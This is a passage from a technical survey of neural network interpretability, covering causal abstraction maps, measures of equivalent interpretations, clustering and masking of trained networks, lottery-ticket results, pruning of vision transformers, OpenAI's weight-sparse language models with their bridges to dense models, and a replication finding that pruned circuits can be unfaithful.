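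Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network does implement every algorithm that some map can align with it, because the map would let someone control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But such an implementation may explain very little. People usually want an explanation to predict what a network will do on untried inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

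A practical test, then, is to fit the map on some inputs and intervene on inputs of a different kind. Sutter and colleagues' map had low accuracy when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Testing on new inputs seems the most useful of these replies, because it exposes a map that has memorised its answers without assuming how the network stores information. However, it cannot distinguish between two explanations that generalise equally well.

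Requiring explanations to hold under more interventions reduces the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network and justify leaving out the parts it omits, as the strict training behind InterpBench does. That would rule out candidates whose excluded units still affect the output, but not the unrestricted maps, because the theorem already covers every combination of swaps that inputs can generate. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Locating them requires a further condition, that each variable has its own separate block of the network.

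Preferring the shorter description would have the advantage of penalising a map that contains a large lookup table. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and proposed several ways to measure it but never agreed on one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that brevity can decide between circuits, because rejecting an entirely different explanation for needing one more unit seems arbitrary. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

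*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a more precise version from computational mechanics, a theory of how systems process information. This version groups a system's histories into the smallest set of states that retains everything needed to predict the future. If the future means only the outputs, though, the shortest description can omit something the network does. For example, the MIPS network for "and" probably stored information it never used. Likewise, the pudding algorithm needs fewer units than the double-sided one, but that does not make it the right description of a double-sided network.

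### Treating several explanations as one

Researchers could also stop looking for a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to predict and control a network, several can be acceptable. Researchers then need a rule for deciding when two explanations are equivalent.

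In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For a given architecture, each interpretation corresponds to the set of weight settings that implement it. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if every member of each set is close to some member of the other. Sun and Toneva measure closeness by the networks' internal activations, since different weights can perform the same computation.

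The definition depends on how detailed an interpretation is. If an interpretation lists the network's whole computation, only that computation implements it. If it states only what the output should be, every network with the right outputs implements it. Sun and Toneva point out that, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, unrestricted maps have the same result as an interpretation that states only the output. All algorithms for a task would then be equivalent, so this approach also needs limits on the maps.

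Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so the activation test that Sun and Toneva used on their permutation networks samples some. It creates a variant of each network by changing parts that seem to play no role in the task, and measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. Each of n rounds makes two comparisons, one for each network. If s is the number of times a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, the score is

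```
1 − |s/n − 1|
```

If the test cannot distinguish the networks, about half the comparisons favour the variant, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva applied the score to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had concluded that models within each family share a circuit and that the two families use different ones. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply their findings to one many times larger.

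Sun and Toneva also prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most the difference between the networks' activations, plus the spread of each interpretation's set of implementations, plus several error terms. When an interpretation is vague, its implementations vary widely, and the bound is so loose that similar activations are weak evidence that the algorithms match.

The results for language models also depend on circuits, because Sun and Toneva made their variants by changing components outside the circuits that other researchers had proposed. If those circuits omit important parts, as the hand-derived circuit for GPT-2 small omits the first MLP layer, some variants may no longer run the original algorithm, and the score would be based on the wrong networks.

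## Modules found by pruning and masking ordinary networks

Most of the methods so far start from a proposed program or circuit. Researchers have also looked for modules in ordinary trained networks without knowing what algorithms the networks run. Between 2019 and 2023, they did this mainly by dividing a network into groups of units with weak connections between them, or by choosing a subtask in advance and searching for a subset of the weights that performs it.

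### Cutting a network where its connections are weak

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph. Each unit is a point, and each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. An algorithm called spectral clustering divides the points into k groups, trying to keep strong links inside groups. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well it succeeds:

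```
n-cut = Σ over groups X of  W(X, rest) / vol(X)
```

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group X. vol(X) is the sum of the link strengths at each unit in X, so a link inside the group counts twice. A lower n-cut means the groups are more cleanly separated, and n-cut divided by k is the average share of a group's link strength that crosses its boundary.

In the XOR network, the best division into two puts the inputs with h1, and h2 with the output. Three links of strength 1 cross the boundary and each group has a volume of 7, so the n-cut is 3/7 + 3/7, or about 0.86. The tenfold rescaling of h2 from the first section leaves the function unchanged, but the best division then puts the inputs with h2, and h1 with the output. Groups based on weight size can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Filan and colleagues standardised the scale when they trained networks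 to be clusterable, but their basic measure uses the trained weights unchanged.

Any uneven set of weights will form some clusters, so the researchers compared each network with 50 copies (100 for the ImageNet networks) whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. The networks classified images, and the pruned ones had lost 90% of their weights. The table shows results for 12 groups, averaged over repeated training runs except in the last row. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image, and dropout randomly switches units off during training.

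| Network and images | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat every shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, handwritten digits, dropout and pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger CNN (VGG), small photographs, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
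| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs, unpruned | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

Pruning made the MLPs more clusterable, but no pruned small CNN was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. The groups are also far from separate. Even in the MLPs with dropout and pruning, about 70% of an average group's link strength is in links that leave the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. All ten networks trained without dropout succeeded and were more clusterable than every shuffled copy, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. When there were too many images to memorise, the effect disappeared. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning. But it is not evidence that each group has a job a person could name, because random labels have no nameable subtasks.

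Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the groups' functions more directly. They split each group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer. Switching off a piece caused severe damage unusually often. However, the typical piece mattered more than a random set in a VGG network trained on ImageNet, but less in the VGG networks trained on small photographs.

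For each piece, they also generated an image that excited its units as strongly as possible. A single image could usually excite a clustered piece more than a random set of units, which suggests that the piece's units detect related features. But the pieces did not specialise in particular image classes, and by one measure they were often less class-specific than random sets. Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to find groups worth studying, because the tests do not identify what any group does.

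### Training a switch for every weight

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that units are only the wires between weights. Two computations can pass through the same unit using different weights, so they searched for modules among the weights themselves:

1. Freeze the trained network and choose a target task, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply.
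2. Give each weight a trainable number l. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), which starts at 0.9.
3. For each batch of examples, draw a 0 or 1 for every weight with these probabilities, multiply the weights by the draws, and measure the error on the target task.
4. Adjust the values of l to reduce the error plus α·Σl. The second term pushes every switch towards off, so a switch tends to stay on only if its weight helps enough with the task.
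5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

The switches are strictly on or off, because partial ones could rescale the weights and change what the network computes. A sampled 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation.

The researchers then asked whether networks use different weights for different jobs, and whether they reuse the same weights when a job comes up twice. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to choose the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. When the researchers applied the addition mask to a feedforward network and set the extra input to multiplication, the network tended to add.

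For the second question, they trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, so a single adder could have computed both sums. A random guess would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
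|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask trained on a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything outside that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same form, using only its ordinary weights.

They also trained a network on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that the network must translate into moves. The network saw all kinds of command, but they then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did badly on combinations such as "jump twice", and the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "jump". They concluded more broadly that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. But the penalty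 removes any weight that is not needed for the subset, and producing "jump" by itself may take only a small part of a general rule. The remaining weights could therefore form a shortcut that the full network does not use.

### Subtasks inside a single task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for modules that perform parts of one task. In one version of the task, the network sees four images, each showing two shapes, and has to find the odd one out. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. In the fourth, at least one of these conditions fails. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each image with a stored template.

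The researchers trained one mask for each condition and ran two tests. If "inside" has its own module, the masked subnetwork should do better when the odd image fails only the "inside" condition than when it fails only "touching". With that subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should do better when the odd image fails only "touching". They repeated the tests with the number of shapes as a condition, and with sentences whose subject and verb must both be singular or both be plural. They used two sizes of the image network ResNet and a small version of BERT.

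In the main statistical analysis, the first test succeeded for all 16 combinations of network, task and subtask, but the second gave a statistically clear result for only eight. For example, ResNet-50 networks trained on "number" and "touching" showed good evidence of a module for "touching" but little for "number", which they seemed to compute more diffusely.

These subnetworks are also much too large to read. The masks for "inside" kept about 141,000 to 189,000 weights in one ResNet-50, and about 2.4 million in another trained on the same task. The subnetworks' names may not describe what they compute. In the sentence task, the subject is always the second word, so a subnetwork that identifies a singular subject may only check the second word. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were studying how subtasks are organised, not how the network performs any one of them. They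 also pruned the "number" and "touching" networks before searching for modules, and the results hardly changed.

### Masks that make untrained networks work

A more serious weakness of the first test is that a mask can create an ability instead of finding one. The XOR network has six weights and therefore 64 possible masks. One of them removes both weights from x2, which leaves h1 = x1 and h2 = 0, so the output is a copy of x1. A researcher who trained a mask to copy the first input would succeed perfectly, although the intact network never computes a copy of x1 at any step.

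In large networks, masks can do this even with random weights. Researchers discovered this while studying the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that a network contains a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that could have learned the task on its own from the same starting weights. To find one, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. On small image tasks, networks with at least 95% of their weights removed still reached full accuracy. They trained poorly if the remaining weights were given new random values instead. The hypothesis concerns which weights can learn a task, so a winning ticket need not be a module with an identifiable function.

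Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that a mask of this kind raised accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10% to nearly 40% before the remaining weights were trained. The mask mostly removes weights that were moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero makes part of the change that training would have made. They then froze random weights and trained only the mask. Their best version gave every weight in a layer the same size and a random sign, and rescaled the surviving weights. It reached 98.0% on the digits, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training.

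Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got similar results on ImageNet. They kept 30% of the weights of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size as the subnetwork. They explain this with a counting argument. Suppose each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of having weights close enough to those of a good network. Treating them as independent, the probability that none does is

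```
(1 − q)^S
```

As the network gets wider, S grows so fast that this probability approaches zero. The effect also occurs in translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used masks to turn untrained weights into a translation system. With a trained embedding layer (the vectors that represent words), it reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

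If a masked subnetwork performs a task, we know only that its weights can do so once the others are removed. The intact network may not use them that way. Penalising masks for keeping many weights helps only to a limited extent, because even a small mask can encode a lot of information. One of the smallest masks that Lepori and colleagues found kept about 24,800 of BERT-Small's 12.8 million weights, and the choice of which weights to keep can encode roughly 260,000 bits.

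When Lepori and colleagues trained masks on untrained networks, they also found subnetworks that performed one subtask and not the other, so the first test is weak evidence about a trained network. The ablation results are better evidence, because the untrained networks did not show the expected pattern and many of the trained networks' results differed clearly from theirs. But this comparison favoured the trained networks, because the researchers chose the mask settings that gave the clearest separation after ablation in each trained network, then used the same settings on the untrained ones. An untrained network also has no working solution for ablation to damage.

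The double-addition result is harder to explain as an artefact of masking. Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for a + b, then tested the remaining ones on c + d without further training. If the mask had merely created an adder, there would be no particular reason to expect the other one to keep working.

Later methods use masks with fewer switches. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the switches on connections between attention heads and MLP layers instead of on single weights. When a switch is off, the method replaces that connection's signal with the signal from an altered version of the input, not with zero. There are far fewer connections than weights, so the mask is less able to create a computation that the original network doesn't perform. But the method still searches for a subset of connections that gives the right outputs, so the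 resulting circuit still needs to be tested by intervening on the intact network.

### Ordinary pruning makes weights simpler, but not decisions

Pruning might still make a network easier to explain, even if researchers cannot trust every module that a mask finds. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on two vision transformers, DeiT-III and DeiT-B, which classify ImageNet photographs. Most of the pruned models lost 70% or 90% of their weights through Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of magnitude and input activation. They were then trained further to recover accuracy. Zhang also trained an unpruned copy further as a control, because further training changes a network even without pruning.

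The weights became more modular after pruning. Zhang measured how far the n-cut of each MLP layer's weights fell below that of shuffled copies. In DeiT-III, this gap grew from 0.27 to 0.54 after 70% pruning and to 1.03 after 90%. Most of the increase at 70% came from which weights pruning removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights in the copies and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% was 0.33.

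To see whether decisions became simpler too, Zhang looked for a circuit in each model for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". A circuit had to reproduce the model's yes-or-no decisions about the class, including its mistakes, when every other node was mean-ablated. The nodes were 74,160 activations throughout the model, including those of the MLP units and the attention heads' queries, keys and values. Zhang selected each circuit with a learned mask, then trimmed it so that all the circuits for a given class matched their own models' decisions equally well.

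| DeiT-III model | Average circuit size, share of nodes | Nodes present in at least 90% of class circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 2.66% |
| 70% pruned, retrained on labels | 15.8% | 2.90% |
| 90% pruned, retrained on labels | 15.8% | 3.11% |

The pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the original model's and were no more separate from one another. They had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. None of these circuits is small, since 15% of the nodes is about 11,000.

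The size comparison depends partly on the method. Removing nodes makes layer normalisation amplify the remaining ones, which can let a few nodes have the effect of many. Zhang limited this amplification. Without the limit, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original model's. When Zhang used resampling ablation instead of mean ablation, one 90% pruned model no longer had clearly larger circuits than the original. None of the alternative settings made the pruned models' circuits clearly smaller.

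A learned mask chose these circuits, so the objection from random networks applies to them. Zhang answered it with a restoration test. Zhang pruned 70% of the original DeiT-III's weights without retraining, then restored some of the weights that had connected nodes in a class's original circuit. Summed over all classes, this recovered 93% of the model's lost confidence in the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes recovered at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after restoration. The circuits therefore contain weights that matter particularly for their own class, but the test does not show what those weights compute.

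Other common measures of interpretability did not improve either. One scores how well a single unit's activation separates a class from other images, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. It fell from 0.853 in the original DeiT-III to 0.773 in the unpruned control and 0.791 in the model with 70% pruning, so retraining explains the drop. Attribution maps, which rank pixels by their importance to a decision, were no better in the pruned models. Deleting the top-ranked pixels lowered these models' confidence faster, but so did deleting pixels in random order, because the models had become more fragile. The maps' advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 to 0.01 at 90% pruning.

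Zhang tested only vision transformers pruned after training. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in language models whose weights were mostly zero during training. Zhang suggests that such training can organise a computation around the few available weights, whereas later pruning only removes weights from an existing computation. Training the same vision transformers with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation.

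## Language models trained with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues kept most of a language model's weights at zero during training, instead of pruning it afterwards as Zhang did. OpenAI announced the results in November 2025 in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, and the machine-learning conference ICML published the group's paper in 2026.

### Keeping only the largest weights

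The models are small GPT-2-style transformers that learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, or channels. Larger OpenAI models generated the 35 billion tokens of training data, including 10 billion of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

Training is ordinary apart from one extra operation. After every update, the procedure finds the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets all the others to zero. In a matrix of six weights with room for two, it would do this:

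```
after the update          after the extra operation
0.90   −0.10    0.40      0.90    0       0
0.05   −0.70    0.30      0      −0.70    0
```

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and the rule also covers biases and token embeddings. The fraction starts at 100% and falls over the first half of training, to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because training still computes gradients for all the weights, and a large enough update will make it larger in magnitude than one of the nonzero weights.

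The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of activations at various points in each layer. One part of the model stays dense, a table of scores for which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store the same statistics.

A unit with few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, so spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce weights. Sparsity also removes most of the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero. The coordinates learned in training are therefore no longer arbitrary.

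*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short online note by one of the researchers, explains why the team restricted the weights. Activation sparsity means that each feature is seldom active, but the features may still have many connections to one another. Setting most weights to zero guarantees few connections and rules out interference weights, which link unrelated features only because those features share units. The note's author considers having to train a new model a downside, but the team accepts it because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

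### Twenty tasks and their circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. In another, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. In others, it has to decide whether a file's name suggests reading or writing, or whether a loop should use `range` or `enumerate`.

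For each task, the researchers search for the smallest part of the model that can still perform it. They divide the model into pieces much smaller than heads and layers. A node is one MLP unit, one channel of a head's query, key or value vector, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, a unit that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

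Each node gets a trainable number, and its switch is on when the number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

```
task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)
```

where c sets the price of a node. When a switch is off, the node's activation stays at its average over the training data, for every token of every prompt. The researchers then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15. Guessing evenly between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69, and a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right token.

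Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a node's activation with its average, because a common alternative can miss part of a circuit. That alternative swaps in the activation the node has on a paired prompt that calls for the other answer. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping preserves the name and the search misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name too, so the circuit has to include that part. In early experiments, swapping gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

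The search also has considerable freedom in two other ways. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. They also let the pruned model rescale and shift its final scores, which they say may not be justified in general.

To measure the benefit of sparsity, they pruned a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. They mainly measured size by the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models because nearly all possible edges between nodes exist in a dense model.

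The circuits also passed a test of necessity. When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed. Ablating larger, more accurate circuits did only slightly more damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, so it is unusual for circuits with so few nodes to pass both tests.

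Making a model wider while holding its number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also shrank the circuits but made the predictions worse. Longer training improved predictions and generally enlarged the circuits.

### Closing a string

The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In these prompts the opening quotation mark always forms a single token with the bracket before it, either `("` or `('`. The circuit then works in three steps:

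1. In the first MLP layer, one unit has a positive activation on both of these tokens. This is the "quote detector". A second unit, the "quote type classifier", is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the token with the opening quotation mark, copies the classifier's value from it, and raises the score of the matching closing token.

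Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value in the full model across all their training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147. A constant is therefore a good approximation, although it does not capture everything the query does.

The two MLP units and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The others presumably matter for other Python code, and describing a weight's role across all Python code is a separate problem. Gao and colleagues think 41 edges is few enough that someone could have found this circuit without starting from the task.

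### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model must close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" of their account of this circuit, compared with "confident" for the one that closes strings.

The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels, which a head in layer 2 adds together to form an open-bracket detector. This head has a query close to zero and the same key at every position, so it attends equally to all tokens and computes an average:

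```
depth signal = open brackets so far / tokens so far
```

The head writes the result, a depth signal, to one residual channel. A head in layer 4 then uses this signal as its query. The layer 4 head also has an attention sink, a built-in alternative to the tokens that takes up the attention when no token scores highly enough, so the softmax and the sink together work as a threshold. In a flat list, most of the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing, but in a nested list it goes to the tokens and the head writes a signal in favour of `]]`.

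An average is not a count, and the difference predicts two kinds of mistake. The figures below are invented, with a threshold of 0.15:

| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Short flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

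Gao and colleagues found that a code comment with unmatched brackets made the real model close a flat list with `]]`, and that lengthening a nested list made it answer `]`. They confirmed the second mistake in the full, unpruned model, where the mistake closely tracked the strength of the depth signal. The bracket network that Huang and colleagues decompiled also works with averages, but it compares them with the share of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate as the averages when the input grows.

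This is better evidence for the circuit than its low loss on the task, because the prediction concerned inputs unlike those used for pruning and was tested on the whole model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists. They may compute an average too, but a network could make such mistakes for other reasons, so the mistakes alone do not show that they do.

This description simplifies the circuit. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two channels to compensate. For example, a head in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel and appears mainly to amplify the signal from layer 2. Replacing its contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004. The main parts have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description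 have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one head copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a second head attends to the token carrying that name and retrieves the type from it. The pair works much like an induction head. The channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

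### Bridges to dense models

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Better training methods could reduce this, since many units currently end up unused. Hardware limits are harder to overcome. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in circuits designed for solid blocks of numbers, which are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues also could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the most advanced dense ones.

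They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. Training has three aims besides ordinary text prediction:

- The encoder and decoder should reproduce each model's activations from the other's.
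- A run that starts in the dense model and crosses a bridge into the sparse one should give the dense model's usual output.
- So should a run that crosses in the opposite direction.

Each of these mixed runs crosses only once, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every layer.

The researchers tested the bridges with a four-layer sparse model whose circuit for closing strings resembles the one above. One of its channels records the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, calculated how this channel would differ if the mark had been single, and used the bridges to add the corresponding change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

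The second experiment used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. Changing the channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

Both edits show that the dense model contains a direction that affects the answer and corresponds to a readable channel in the sparse model. They do not establish that the two models compute the answer in the same way, because each bridge translates activations at one point and a dense model could compute the same information differently. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a large model's behaviour on everything.

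### A replication finds circuits the model does not use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reported a replication on natural language. Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, and the others had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. There were three tasks:

- Choose "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
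- Choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
- End a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, not edges, so the sparse models' advantage is not just due to having fewer edges per node. However, the four models did not have equal numbers of nonzero weights.

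The circuits also looked readable. In the circuit for "him" and "her", a head attends most strongly to the beginning of the prompt, where the first name is, and picks up that name's gender. Drori then checked whether the original models worked the same way and found several reasons to doubt it.

In the simplest check, Drori turned the "he" or "she" task into nonsense by making the right answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary task. But there is no reason to expect the intact model to continue "when leo went to the woods" with "is". The network represents gender, and pruning can apparently reconnect that information to an arbitrary output, much as masks can extract abilities from random networks.

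In a circuit for the ordinary task, pruning removed an attention pattern. The original head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but the pruned head has no query or key nodes, so it attends equally to every token. It still works because its only remaining value channels are strongly active on names and hardly active elsewhere, so an average over all tokens contains little except the name's gender. The full model could not have relied on this shortcut, and the circuit does not show how the full model finds the name.

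Some nodes also changed their meaning. Drori compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1651 in layer 0, "him" or "her" task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Node 244 in layer 1's attention output, same task | At the last token, indicates the first person's gender | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
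| Node 1455 in layer 1's MLP output, punctuation task | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | Does not separate questions from statements |

Such changes are possible because a node's activation depends on its inputs, and pruning replaces most of them with zeros. In the XOR network, a mask that removed x2 likewise turned h1 from a counter into a copy of x1. These changes also limit what a test of necessity can establish, because a node may be essential to the full model but have a different role there than in the circuit.

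### Two rules that fit the same prompts

Drori's last test used prompts in which the two people always had opposite genders, so two simple rules give the same answers. One chooses the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, and the other chooses the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both give "him". If the second name is also male, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

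The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on prompts with two people of the same gender, so it could not have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, using only opposite-gender prompts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits relied on the second rule, so they gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

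The model had learned something close to the first rule, so the search should have recovered that rule. But the prompts used for pruning could not distinguish the two rules, and a penalty on the number of nodes favours whichever rule needs fewer nodes. The mask that Csordás and colleagues trained on a subset of SCAN commands may have found a shortcut for the same reason.

Variation between seeds is also a problem, because a researcher who ran the search once might have found either rule. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of learned masks. The masks usually produce sparser circuits than other methods, but the result can depend on chance and on settings such as the learning rate.

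### How layer normalisation helps small circuits

Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. Drori also found that small circuits benefit from this effect, which Zhang limited in vision transformers.

Suppose that 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right token, and that the stream has a size of 10. Together they add 5, which becomes 0.5 after normalisation divides it by 10. A circuit with only five of these nodes adds 0.5, but if pruning has also reduced the stream's size to 1, the signal is still 0.5 after normalisation. The five nodes then have the same effect as all 50 did in the full model, where they supplied only a tenth of the signal.

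To close this loophole, Drori ran the original model, saved the numbers it divided by, and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then contribute 0.5/10, or 0.05. With this correction, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss.

The correction did not make the circuits reliably faithful. It produced more circuits that handled same-gender prompts correctly in one model, but gave worse results in a smaller model. Drori tuned the search separately for each case and warned that lucky or unlucky settings could explain the difference.

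### What the criticism affects

Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence for or against sparse training. A sparse model still has far fewer connections to trace, whatever the tracing method. However, the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models comes from pruning both with this method. Drori proposed building a search that rewards faithfulness and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

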